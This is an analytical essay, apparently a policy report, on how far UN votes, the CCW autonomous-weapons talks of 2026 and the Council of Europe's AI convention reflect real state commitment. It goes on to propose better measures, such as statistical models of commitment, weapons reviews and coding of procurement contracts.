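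The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon, is an exception to the apparent link between votes and sales. It flies over an area for hours, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source. Its crew chooses the area but not the particular radar, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon much better than most of the drones in the news. China, India, South Korea and Türkiye all bought it, mostly around the turn of the century.

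Four countries that own the Harpy, an Israeli-made weapon, have voted differently on the autonomous weapons resolutions. South Korea has voted for them, China and Türkiye have abstained each time, and India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Israel abstained twice and then voted no. The four countries bought the Harpy two decades before the resolutions, so the purchases break no pledge. A better test of the resolutions' effect would be whether a yes vote has led any government to cancel an order or rewrite a contract, and there is no public case of that.

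### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one on blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

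The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a "rolling text", which it revised after each session. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement from 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert group adopted its report in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement by 128 countries, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. That is the convention's entire membership, but a text passes by consensus when nobody objects, so the figure includes governments that said nothing, did not attend, or disliked the result but let it through. Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken the text.

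The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and by midweek 98 states backed a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its membership. The count was far below the 163 yes votes in New York that autumn, though the CCW has fewer members.

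*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed in a closed meeting over the last two days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets; "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" offered as alternatives |
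| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted, and the conference cannot adopt a text until they are gone. Any government can therefore hold up a text by bracketing a phrase, which favours the governments least concerned about the talks failing. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without agreement the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons. The governments that wanted a treaty were keen to avoid that, but Russia apparently was not, so it could respond to each concession by asking for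 another. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

Løvold's account should be read with some care because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports about Russia's motives is hallway talk. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, confirms the outcome and says that advocates blamed Russia most. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The evidence that Russia forced the final changes is stronger than the evidence about what the American delegation did that night.

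Under the new two-year mandate, governments are to develop an instrument by 2028, but they have not settled whether it will be legally binding. Turning it into a protocol would take another consensus decision, so Russia or the United States could still block that step. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026.

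Losing the word "negotiate" in the CCW's mandate mattered less than campaigners suggested, and probably hurt supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons less than losing "protocol". In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention from the start, and its members could vote when they failed to agree. The CCW's mandate names only "an instrument", and any state can still block a decision.

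### Could the votes become law anyway?

International lawyers argue that these votes can matter because customary law can bind states that have signed nothing. A customary rule needs a general practice among states and a shared belief that the law requires it, and votes in the Assembly can be evidence of that belief. A long run of resolutions passed by large majorities might therefore create a rule on autonomous weapons even if the Geneva talks never produce one.

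The International Court of Justice dealt with a very similar argument in 1996, when it advised on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges accepted that Assembly resolutions can sometimes show that a legal belief is emerging, depending on their content and the conditions in which states adopted them. They found that the many resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish such a belief, because so many states had voted no or abstained.

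Most of the AI resolutions have the opposite problem, with overwhelming majorities but little content. The Assembly expresses concern, encourages exchanges and calls on the CCW to finish its work, and a vote for more talks doesn't show that a state believes the law forbids anything. The nuclear command text does state something like a rule, but it drew 9 no votes and 44 abstentions. In an earlier case the Court also gave special weight to the practice of the states whose interests a rule particularly affects. For autonomous weapons those would surely include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, none of which voted yes in 2025. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

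A rule against autonomous weapons in customary international law would also depend on state practice, which is harder to secure than votes. Governments are developing and buying these weapons and testing them in Ukraine. If most governments come to treat machine selection of targets as normal, customary law could come to permit it. The UN votes might slow that down by giving lawyers and parliaments something to cite, but they cannot outweigh the purchases for long.

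### Negotiating without the objectors

The other reply is that a majority of states can write a treaty without Russia's consent. Canada and its partners wrote the landmine treaty this way, and it changed the conduct of some states that never joined. Stop Killer Robots has urged governments to begin negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, previously led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, which a majority also negotiated without the main powers.

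The First Committee voted for those nuclear negotiations on 27 October 2016, by 123 to 38 with 16 abstentions. North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon seven weeks earlier, was the only nuclear-armed state to vote yes. Neither it nor any other nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and 122 governments adopted the treaty in 2017. Nine years later, the treaty has not visibly altered any nuclear arsenal.

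Autonomous weapons fall between the two. Like landmines, they can be cheap and are made by many countries, so a ban could cover many producers. But armies were already finding they could do without landmines, whereas jamming makes autonomous weapons more useful every year.

Germany, South Korea, France and Britain make these weapons and vote for the UN resolutions in New York. The strength of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would depend heavily on whether they joined the talks, since none of the seven governments that proposed negotiations in Geneva is a leading producer. If the four joined, the treaty would bind armies that are buying such systems now. Without them, it might gather a hundred signatures from states with little to give up. Several of the four would be reluctant to sign rules that the United States, their main ally, would ignore in a joint operation.

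### Voting on the forum

The committee vote on civilian AI in November 2026 complicates all of these counts. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, introduced a draft on AI governance in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. It passed by 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions.

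Kommersant quotes a sentence from the Russian draft about respecting, protecting and promoting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The United States had put almost the same sentence into its AI resolution of March 2024, which more than 120 states co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. The 57 governments that opposed the Russian draft two and a half years later had probably not changed their position on human rights.

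Their stated reasons were mostly about procedure and control. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital process before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates of the existing bodies. The American objections, as in earlier votes, went further. In February the Assembly had approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong American opposition (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

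The votes on military AI show some signs of the same pattern. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons created a new forum in New York, and fifteen states abstained. The 2025 resolution returned the work to the CCW in Geneva, and seven of the fifteen (Egypt, Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine) neither abstained nor voted against it. Some may have been absent, but it is more likely that they preferred a more modest text that favoured Geneva than that all seven changed their views on autonomous weapons at once. The American vote against the military AI resolution that year was also partly an objection to the forum.

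Russia's opposition to the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons seems to be about more than the forum. It has voted against every one of them and has long argued that the subject belongs in the CCW. But when the CCW was ready to negotiate in November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", even though the rules gave it a veto over every word of the outcome.

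## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius that September. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, so it does not yet bind any of its signatories.

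### What parties would have to do

If a city in a country bound by the convention buys software that selects welfare claims for investigation, the national government must have measures in place to assess and reduce the risks that such software poses to people's rights, including testing before first use "where appropriate" (Council of Europe, 2024). Officials must document the system, and claimants must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to an authority. An independent body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources must oversee compliance. The government must also report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Bletchley and REAIM texts do not require such reports.

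The same duties apply when a company runs the software on the city's behalf. The Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty (2024) includes public procurement among the activities covered. A government that took the convention seriously would therefore probably change the terms of its contracts, and outsiders could check whether it had.

Other duties are weaker. Governments must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, "as appropriate for the context". They must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but they do not have to ban any.

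Many of the convention's articles oblige parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose that phrase so that governments could rely on existing laws, and the commentary also accepts guidance and other non-binding administrative measures. The drafters intended to make sure that existing human rights obligations apply to AI, not to create new ones. A country with a working data protection law, rules against discrimination and an ombudsman might therefore ratify without passing any new law, and the convention would require little change there.

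Enforcement is also light. A conference of the parties can make recommendations, governments are to settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention has no court of its own. However, CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) points out that ratifying the European Convention on Human Rights is a condition of Council of Europe membership, so members already answer to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court has cited other Council of Europe treaties when deciding cases, so the AI convention may one day influence its judgments. The Court does not cover the United States, Japan or other signatories outside the organization.

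### Twenty-one signatories, one ratification, no parties

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories have to ratify, including three member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. If the fifth came in December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

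According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, ten signatories joined on the first day, including the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris AI summit closed. By the Council of Europe's (2026) count, Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, a month after the EU ratified the convention. No further signature or ratification was publicly known by early December.

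Only 58 governments and organizations can sign the convention: the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states that took part in the negotiations. Comparing its 21 signatories with the 167 governments that voted for the UN resolution on military AI would therefore be unfair. China and India did not take part in the negotiations. They could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every existing party agreed to invite them.

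A signature alone commits a government to very little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it does not have to carry out any of the articles. The AI convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is hard to think of an act that would defeat that purpose without also violating older human rights treaties. A signatory that passes no AI law is not in breach. A government can also end this duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

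For now the EU's legal position is nearly the same, because a government that has ratified a treaty owes only this limited duty until the treaty takes effect. The EU's courts have applied this principle to the EU itself.

The count of 21 signatories overstates commitment to the convention. The Biden administration signed for the United States two months before the 2024 election. The Trump administration has rejected international governance of AI and has shown no public interest in ratifying, but the count still includes the United States. Israel signed on the same day as the United States and has not ratified either.

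The count also understates the convention's reach, because the EU is one signatory but acts for 27 countries with about 450 million people. None of the 27 has signed separately, probably because the AI Act has given the EU the power to act for them on most of what the convention covers.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 |
| Countries covered by those signatures, counting each EU member | 47 |
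| Ratifications | 1 |
| Countries covered by that ratification | 27 |
| Ratifications by members of the Council of Europe | 0 |
| Parties that the convention binds | 0 |

Accurate counts of countries range from none to 47, so sceptics and supporters of the convention can each cite a figure that suits them. Even the figure of 27, the number of EU member states, needs qualifying, because the EU ratified only for matters within its own powers, and its members keep some powers of their own.

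Some published accounts also misstate the convention's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), on an AI auditing firm's website, reported that Britain, France and Norway had ratified and that the convention would take effect that November. Britain and Norway had only signed, and France had not itself signed. After the EU ratified, CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* described the EU as a party alongside individual member states, although no member state had signed and the convention had no parties.

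### Defence, security and research

The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters had little choice about this, because they took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organization out of defence. The only binding treaty on AI therefore does not apply to targeting software, autonomous weapons or anything else that the REAIM summits discuss, and a government's signature on it is not evidence of its position on military AI.

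The treatment of national security was more disputed. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. But the convention does not define national security interests or assign anyone to check a government's claim that they are at stake. The convention applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but a government can exempt an intelligence service's use of the same software to follow a suspected terrorist.

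CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that in September 2023 civil society groups asked the negotiators either not to mention national security or to treat it only as a ground for restricting rights, and to require that any restriction be set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The groups feared that an exemption would help authoritarian governments. The negotiators kept the exemption. Conditions very similar to those the groups requested appear in the commentary, but the Council of Europe does not regard the commentary as an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

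The convention's national security exemption matters more for signatories outside the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights than in Europe, where a person under surveillance can still take the government to that court.

The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. This leaves out most training and internal testing of frontier models, the stage that worried the governments that called for control of those models in September 2026.

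Federal states may also reserve the right to apply the convention through their central governments and only encourage their states or provinces to follow. If the United States ever ratified with this reservation, the federal government would not have to override state law on AI. The convention allows no other reservations, but the drafters had already written into the text most of the exceptions that governments would have wanted.

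### Three answers on private companies

Private companies build and run most AI systems, and the convention lets each party choose how to cover them. A party can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". Under both options it must address the risks, but the Council of Europe's commentary accepts voluntary measures as one way to do so. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and companies. There was disagreement over companies during the negotiations, and CAIDP's page cites a January 2024 report that the EU was preparing to oppose an exemption for the private sector.

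Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have done so. Consider employers in Oslo, Kyiv and Lyon that each use software to rank job applicants:

- Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies. Once it is bound, an applicant in Oslo should be able to find out enough about the software to challenge a rejection. Norway belongs to the EU's single market and has been preparing a law based on the AI Act, so the declaration may add little to what Norwegian employers would face anyway.
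- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name them. It could meet the duty with a law, with official guidance or perhaps with an industry code, and the applicant in Kyiv cannot yet tell which. Ukraine also declared that the convention would not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.
- The EU declared that it would apply the principles and duties to companies by implementing the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might contribute. The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so an employer in Lyon will have specific duties under it, such as human oversight.

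A count of signatories does not reflect the differences among these three declarations. The other 18 signatories have not declared how they would treat companies, so nobody can say how much the convention would require of them. A party can also amend its declaration at any time, and nothing prevents it from replacing the convention's duties with looser measures.

### Does the convention constrain the EU?

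The EU seems to have accepted duties that it had already imposed on itself. The AI Act took effect five weeks before the signing in Vilnius. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, greeted the signing with "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and its memorandum, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), began by presenting the AI Act as existing EU law. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and describes the convention as integrating existing EU policies into an international framework. The sequence resembles von Stein's finding that governments changed their conduct on currency restrictions before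 accepting the obligation.

A better question than how many parties have signed the convention is whether it will stop the EU from weakening its own law. An early test was an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, ten weeks after ratification. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026. The high-risk category covers software used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and border control, and the Council of Europe's commentary also mentions these as uses that could harm people's rights. The EU therefore delayed the parts of its law that do most to implement the convention, although the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images.

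The delay broke no obligation, because the convention was not in force. Even if the convention had been in force, the delay would probably have been lawful. Until December 2027, the applicant in Lyon is still protected by data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by machine, and by laws against discrimination. The EU could present these laws as measures that it "maintains". Parties that belong to the EU also apply EU rules among themselves, so the convention would matter mainly in the EU's dealings with other parties.

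The convention could later constrain the EU in one respect. The EU's treaties rank above its ordinary legislation, so once the convention takes effect, judges will have to interpret the AI Act consistently with it where they can. A future Commission that wanted to repeal the AI Act would then need to show that another measure served the same purpose. Most of the convention's articles are probably too general for a court to strike down an EU law for violating them, so the constraint would be weak, though stronger than that of any summit declaration.

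### Data protection also started slowly

Supporters of the convention can fairly reply that treaties take time. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention (Convention 108) also needed five ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* gives the dates for comparing the two.

| | Data protection convention | AI convention |
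|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 28 January 1981 | 5 September 2024 |
| First ratification | After 20 months (Sweden) | After 20 months (EU) |
| Signatories after 27 months | 15 | 21 |
| Ratifications after 27 months | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth ratification | After nearly 53 months | – |
| Took effect | 1 October 1985 | – |

The AI convention is one ratification behind where the Council of Europe's data protection convention was at the same stage, or well ahead if the EU is counted as 27 countries. At the earlier convention's pace, it would receive its fifth ratification in January 2029. The data protection convention now has 55 parties, including some in Africa and Latin America, so a count taken in 1983 would have been a poor guide to its eventual importance.

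Early signatures of the data protection convention predicted which governments would join much better than when they would join. All 15 governments that signed in its first 27 months eventually ratified it, but the median gap between signing and ratifying was a little over seven years, and Türkiye took 35 years. Those 15 were all members of the Council of Europe, so their record is a weak guide to what the United States, Japan or Israel will do.

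The data protection convention also gave governments a reason to ratify that the AI convention lacks. A party could not normally block personal data from going to another party on privacy grounds, but it could block data from going to a country outside the treaty. British companies that handled foreign data risked losing access to it if Britain stayed out, and this was one of the reasons Parliament passed the Data Protection Act of 1984. Britain ratified three years later. A foreign company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the AI Act whether or not its own government has ratified the AI convention.

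A treaty can also stall after a slow start. In 2018 the Council of Europe opened a protocol to modernize its data protection convention. By May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, 33 states had ratified it and Moldova had consented to be bound by signing, but it had still not taken effect. The protocol needs 38 parties, whereas the original convention took effect in 1985 with five. Whether a treaty is in force therefore depends partly on the threshold its drafters set, and the AI convention's drafters set a low one.

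Switzerland may provide the first good evidence of whether the AI convention changes domestic law. In February 2025, six weeks before Switzerland signed, its government decided to ratify and asked officials to draft the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. Switzerland is not bound by the AI Act and has no general AI law. If its parliament passes new duties on transparency or supervision in order to ratify, the convention will deserve some of the credit. If parliament finds that existing law is enough, Switzerland will add to the number of ratifications without changing its practice.

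## Measures that could replace the count, and the case for counting

A Swiss ratification adds one to the count whether it brings strict new duties or changes nothing. A better measure would also include new laws and anything else a government does about AI. Weighting endorsers by military spending, as in the comparison of the REAIM summits, doesn't solve this, because the weighted total still depends on a single act by each government, its endorsement.

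### Estimating commitment from many policies

Tyler Girard's *Reconciling the Theoretical and Empirical Study of International Norms*, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021, presents a way to combine many acts into one measure. Girard studied the norm that lesbian, gay and bisexual people should have equal rights, using 13 policies in 196 countries from 1990 to 2017.

Girard treats a country's commitment to a norm as something that can't be observed directly, and estimates it from the whole set of related policies. Exam boards similarly infer a student's ability from answers to easy and hard questions. Earlier researchers had often treated a single policy as proof that a country had adopted a norm, but the result then depends largely on which policy they chose. If decriminalizing gay sex counts as adoption, a country that did only that gets the same score as one that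 also recognizes same-sex marriages.

In a model of this kind, the chance that a country has adopted a given policy is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the country's commitment to the norm. The scale is arbitrary, and zero usually stands for an average country.
- b is the difficulty of the policy. A country whose commitment equals b has an even chance of adopting it.
- a is how sharply that chance rises as commitment increases. If a is close to zero, committed and uncommitted countries are about equally likely to adopt the policy.
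- exp is the exponential function, which keeps P between 0 and 1.

A computer estimates all these values together from the record of which countries adopted which policies. A policy gets a high b if few countries have it, and a high a if the countries that have it also tend to have most of the other policies.

Suppose researchers applied this to AI and found that a was 1.5 both for endorsing a declaration, which is easy (b = −1), and for adopting a binding procurement rule, which is hard (b = 1.5).

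| Act | Weakly committed state (θ = 0) | Strongly committed state (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a declaration | 82% | 98% |
| Adopts a binding procurement rule | 10% | 50% |

Suppose an observer initially thinks a state is equally likely to be strongly or weakly committed. If the state endorses the declaration, the chance that it is strongly committed rises only to 54 percent, since most weakly committed states would have endorsed it too. If it adopts the procurement rule, the chance rises to 84 percent.

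When a declaration is easy to endorse, not endorsing it is stronger evidence about a state's commitment than endorsing it. If the state does not endorse, the chance that it is strongly committed falls to 11 percent, because nearly every strongly committed state would have endorsed. That calculation assumes that governments stay away for lack of commitment, but they also have other reasons. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on five regional consultations that the REAIM organizers held in 2025. Some Latin American governments objected that the Seoul text's reference to nuclear weapons could make those weapons seem legitimate. A few governments said they had seen the text only at the summit, and others had no ministry with clear authority to approve it. Many governments that had not endorsed continued to attend the consultations.

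An endorsement should therefore have a lower *a* than a procurement rule. If *a* were 1.5 for both, a state with only the endorsement and a state with only the rule would each get an estimated 40 percent chance of strong commitment. If *a* is 0.5 for the endorsement and still 1.5 for the rule, the state with only the rule gets 76 percent and the state with only the endorsement gets 41. The United States resembles the state with only the rule, since it has detailed rules on autonomous weapons but did not endorse the A Coruña text.

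The model can capture only what the chosen acts have in common. If researchers fed it only endorsements and votes, θ would measure how readily a government's diplomats support texts. The model also treats each adoption as a separate decision once commitment is known, which is wrong for the EU, where the AI Act gave 27 countries the same rules at once. A high θ does not show why a state is committed, so the problem of selection effects remains. Researchers can, however, estimate θ for each year and check whether it rose before or after a state signed something.

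### Policies and statements that governments publish

Girard could look up whether a country had passed a law. Evidence on military AI is much less complete, although several organizations now collect it. UNIDIR's *Policy portals* describes an online database that profiles the AI policies of all 193 UN members. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024) says the information comes from official open sources and material that governments volunteer, so each profile's completeness depends on what the government chooses to disclose.

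Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, runs a map that compares rules on defence AI in 45 countries. MacKenzie writes in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* that one of its main findings is that "enforcement is the weak link". Much of what governments have published is guidance or political signalling that places no binding requirements on buying or deploying a system. Publishing a strategy is therefore probably closer to endorsing a declaration than to adopting a procurement rule.

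The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) found military AI activity in all 73 countries it covers, but a relevant strategy or policy in only 54. The other 19 are developing or acquiring the technology with no published policy. The figure of 54 is generous, because the tracker counts national AI strategies that merely have security implications. It also leaves out the United States and China, which together account for about 45 percent of world military spending.

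Other trackers record countries' positions. According to *The Political Landscape* (2025), the monitoring group Automated Decision Research counted 129 of 195 countries in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons, 12 against and 54 undecided. This is more precise than a vote total, because researchers sort countries by what they support rather than by whether they accepted a compromise text. But a government can favour binding rules in a speech and still buy autonomous weapons.

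National submissions to the UN might be the best unused source of evidence. The military AI resolution of December 2024 instructed the Secretary-General to ask governments for their views, and they had about two months to reply. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) prints 31 replies from member states. At most a fifth of the 159 governments that voted for the resolution replied in time. China, Russia, Israel, India and Britain replied, but the United States did not. Egypt was the only African country to reply.

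A similar request on autonomous weapons in 2024 drew 73 replies. In the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin suggest that states have more capacity to deal with that subject, or at least more developed positions on it, which is plausible after a decade of talks in Geneva. Replying takes more work than voting yes, so a reply would be a useful item of middling difficulty in a model like Girard's. Researchers could also check whether each reply cites a domestic rule by title and date. The replies are still governments' own accounts of themselves, and most will describe their best features.

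### Weapons reviews

Evidence about weapons reviews comes closer to measuring what states do. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges more than 170 states to review new weapons, but fewer than 20 are known to do so. The lower figure dates from 2019, and some states may review weapons without disclosing it. Even so, known compliance is below 12 percent for a legally binding rule that is almost fifty years old.

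The United States and Israel review new weapons although they have not joined the protocol, and many parties to it apparently conduct no reviews. A list of parties would therefore be a misleading guide to which governments review their weapons.

Legal reviews of AI are harder than reviews of a rifle or a shell, for several reasons given by Goussac and Liivoja (2026) in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*. Suppliers keep updating their models after delivery, so it is unclear when a changed system counts as new and needs another review. A model may fail in conditions that its training data did not include. The company that built it often holds the information the reviewers need, and may treat it as a trade secret. A review also applies existing law without settling what the law ought to forbid, so two governments could review the same drone properly and reach opposite conclusions about how to use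 it.

Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have legitimate reasons to keep the outcomes of reviews secret, but they think governments could disclose how they conduct reviews, at what stages and which standards they apply. Some already do. Experts from eight states, including Australia, Britain and the United States, compared their practices in Sydney in 2024. The abstract of the meeting's report, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2024) in *Weapons*, calls the practice of legal reviews "far from universal". Government experts again presented their national procedures at a third meeting, in Geneva, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A researcher could turn reports like these into yes-or-no items, such as whether a state repeats its review after a major software update.

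### Contract clauses

Contracts may be the hardest evidence to obtain, but they can reveal priorities that a strategy document would leave out. The news site The Intercept had to sue under the US freedom of information law to get records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The records show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). An outsider would not have expected that requirement from reading the US Political Declaration or the Pentagon's Ethical Principles.

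Companies also disclose selectively. OpenAI published only part of its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, and Lawfare pointed out that the company had not said what kind of contract it was. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot be sure what effect the published limits have.

Small differences in wording matter. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that one US government clause for AI contracts requires suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful government purpose". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense (2026) that a US memorandum of June 2026 would guide the officials negotiating contracts, but that its effect "depends on the contract you write".

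Researchers could code each published contract for whether the buyer can inspect test results, whether it gets usage logs, whether the supplier must give notice before changing the model, and whether the contract names the permitted uses. They would disagree about how to code some clauses. A clause allowing any lawful use removes the supplier's own limits, which looks looser, but someone who thinks elected governments should set the limits could see it as neutral. Publishing the coding rules would at least let readers see how much the results depend on such choices.

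### Incidents, and the problem of secrecy

Incident reports would come closest to showing what AI does once armed forces use it. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor depend heavily on news coverage and mostly contain civilian cases. No agreement on military AI obliges governments to report incidents to each other. Afina writes that during the 2025 consultations, participants in an exercise about a malfunctioning AI system suggested that governments could report such events internationally and learn from them, but this is still only a suggestion.

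If incident reporting began, the first figures would be easy to misread, because the countries with the most reported incidents would probably be those that investigated and published most. Human rights monitors similarly found more abuse once they looked harder.

Secrecy affects every source in this section to different degrees. Armed forces classify most of their doctrine, review decisions and usage logs, but democracies tend to publish more of the rest. If researchers treated unpublished rules as nonexistent, they would end up measuring governments' openness. For China, *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study commissioned by UNIDIR, had to rely on an older Brookings Institution report, which found that no one could judge the maturity of the country's capabilities with high confidence.

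Even the best evidence of implementation can be unusable. In the 2025 consultations, officials described a compliance unit inside one country's armed forces and another country's framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Afina's report names neither country, which probably made the officials more willing to talk but means no one can add these measures to a database.

A statistical model can leave missing answers blank and give a range for θ. The range would be too wide to rank China against a country such as France. This is less satisfying than a full ranking, but it would accurately reflect how little outsiders know.

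Governments could narrow those ranges by answering a standard questionnaire. UNIDIR hosts a national survey on how states implement the UN's norms for cyberspace and a database of national measures under the Biological Weapons Convention. A survey on military AI could ask whether a state reviews decision-support software as well as weapons, and whether its contracts give it access to test data. A government could answer these questions without exposing any capability. Nobody could verify the answers, but parliaments and journalists could challenge them.

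### What counting does well

Until such data exist, the practical alternative to counting endorsements is often to measure nothing. Anyone can also check a list of signatories in a few minutes for free, whereas an estimate of θ depends on which policies researchers include and how they code them. And it is harder for a government to dispute its own signature than to dismiss a think tank's index as biased.

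Counts can also be compared over time if the text stays the same. The Mine Ban Treaty has imposed the same obligations since it took effect, so a change in its membership is a change in how many states accept those obligations. Most UN votes on AI can't be compared this way, because the resolutions asked for different things from year to year. The US Political Declaration and the Council of Europe convention are better suited to counting. The declaration's text was fixed, so the endorsers it gained after November 2023 show that acceptance grew, although they do not show that any armed forces changed their rules.

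A sharp fall in the count can be an early warning, because governments rarely leave an agreement that places no burden on them. But this depends on what people are counting. Five members had to give formal notice before leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which let other members respond before the withdrawals took effect. Votes on the annual resolution gave no warning, because they had reached a record only a few months earlier.

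The 2025 consultations also support a statistical argument for the count. Officials from several countries said that having a national AI policy had made it easier to endorse the REAIM texts, and officials from countries without one said the lack of one was an obstacle. If so, a list of endorsers is partly a list of governments that already have policies, and the count would track conduct to some degree even if endorsing changed nothing.

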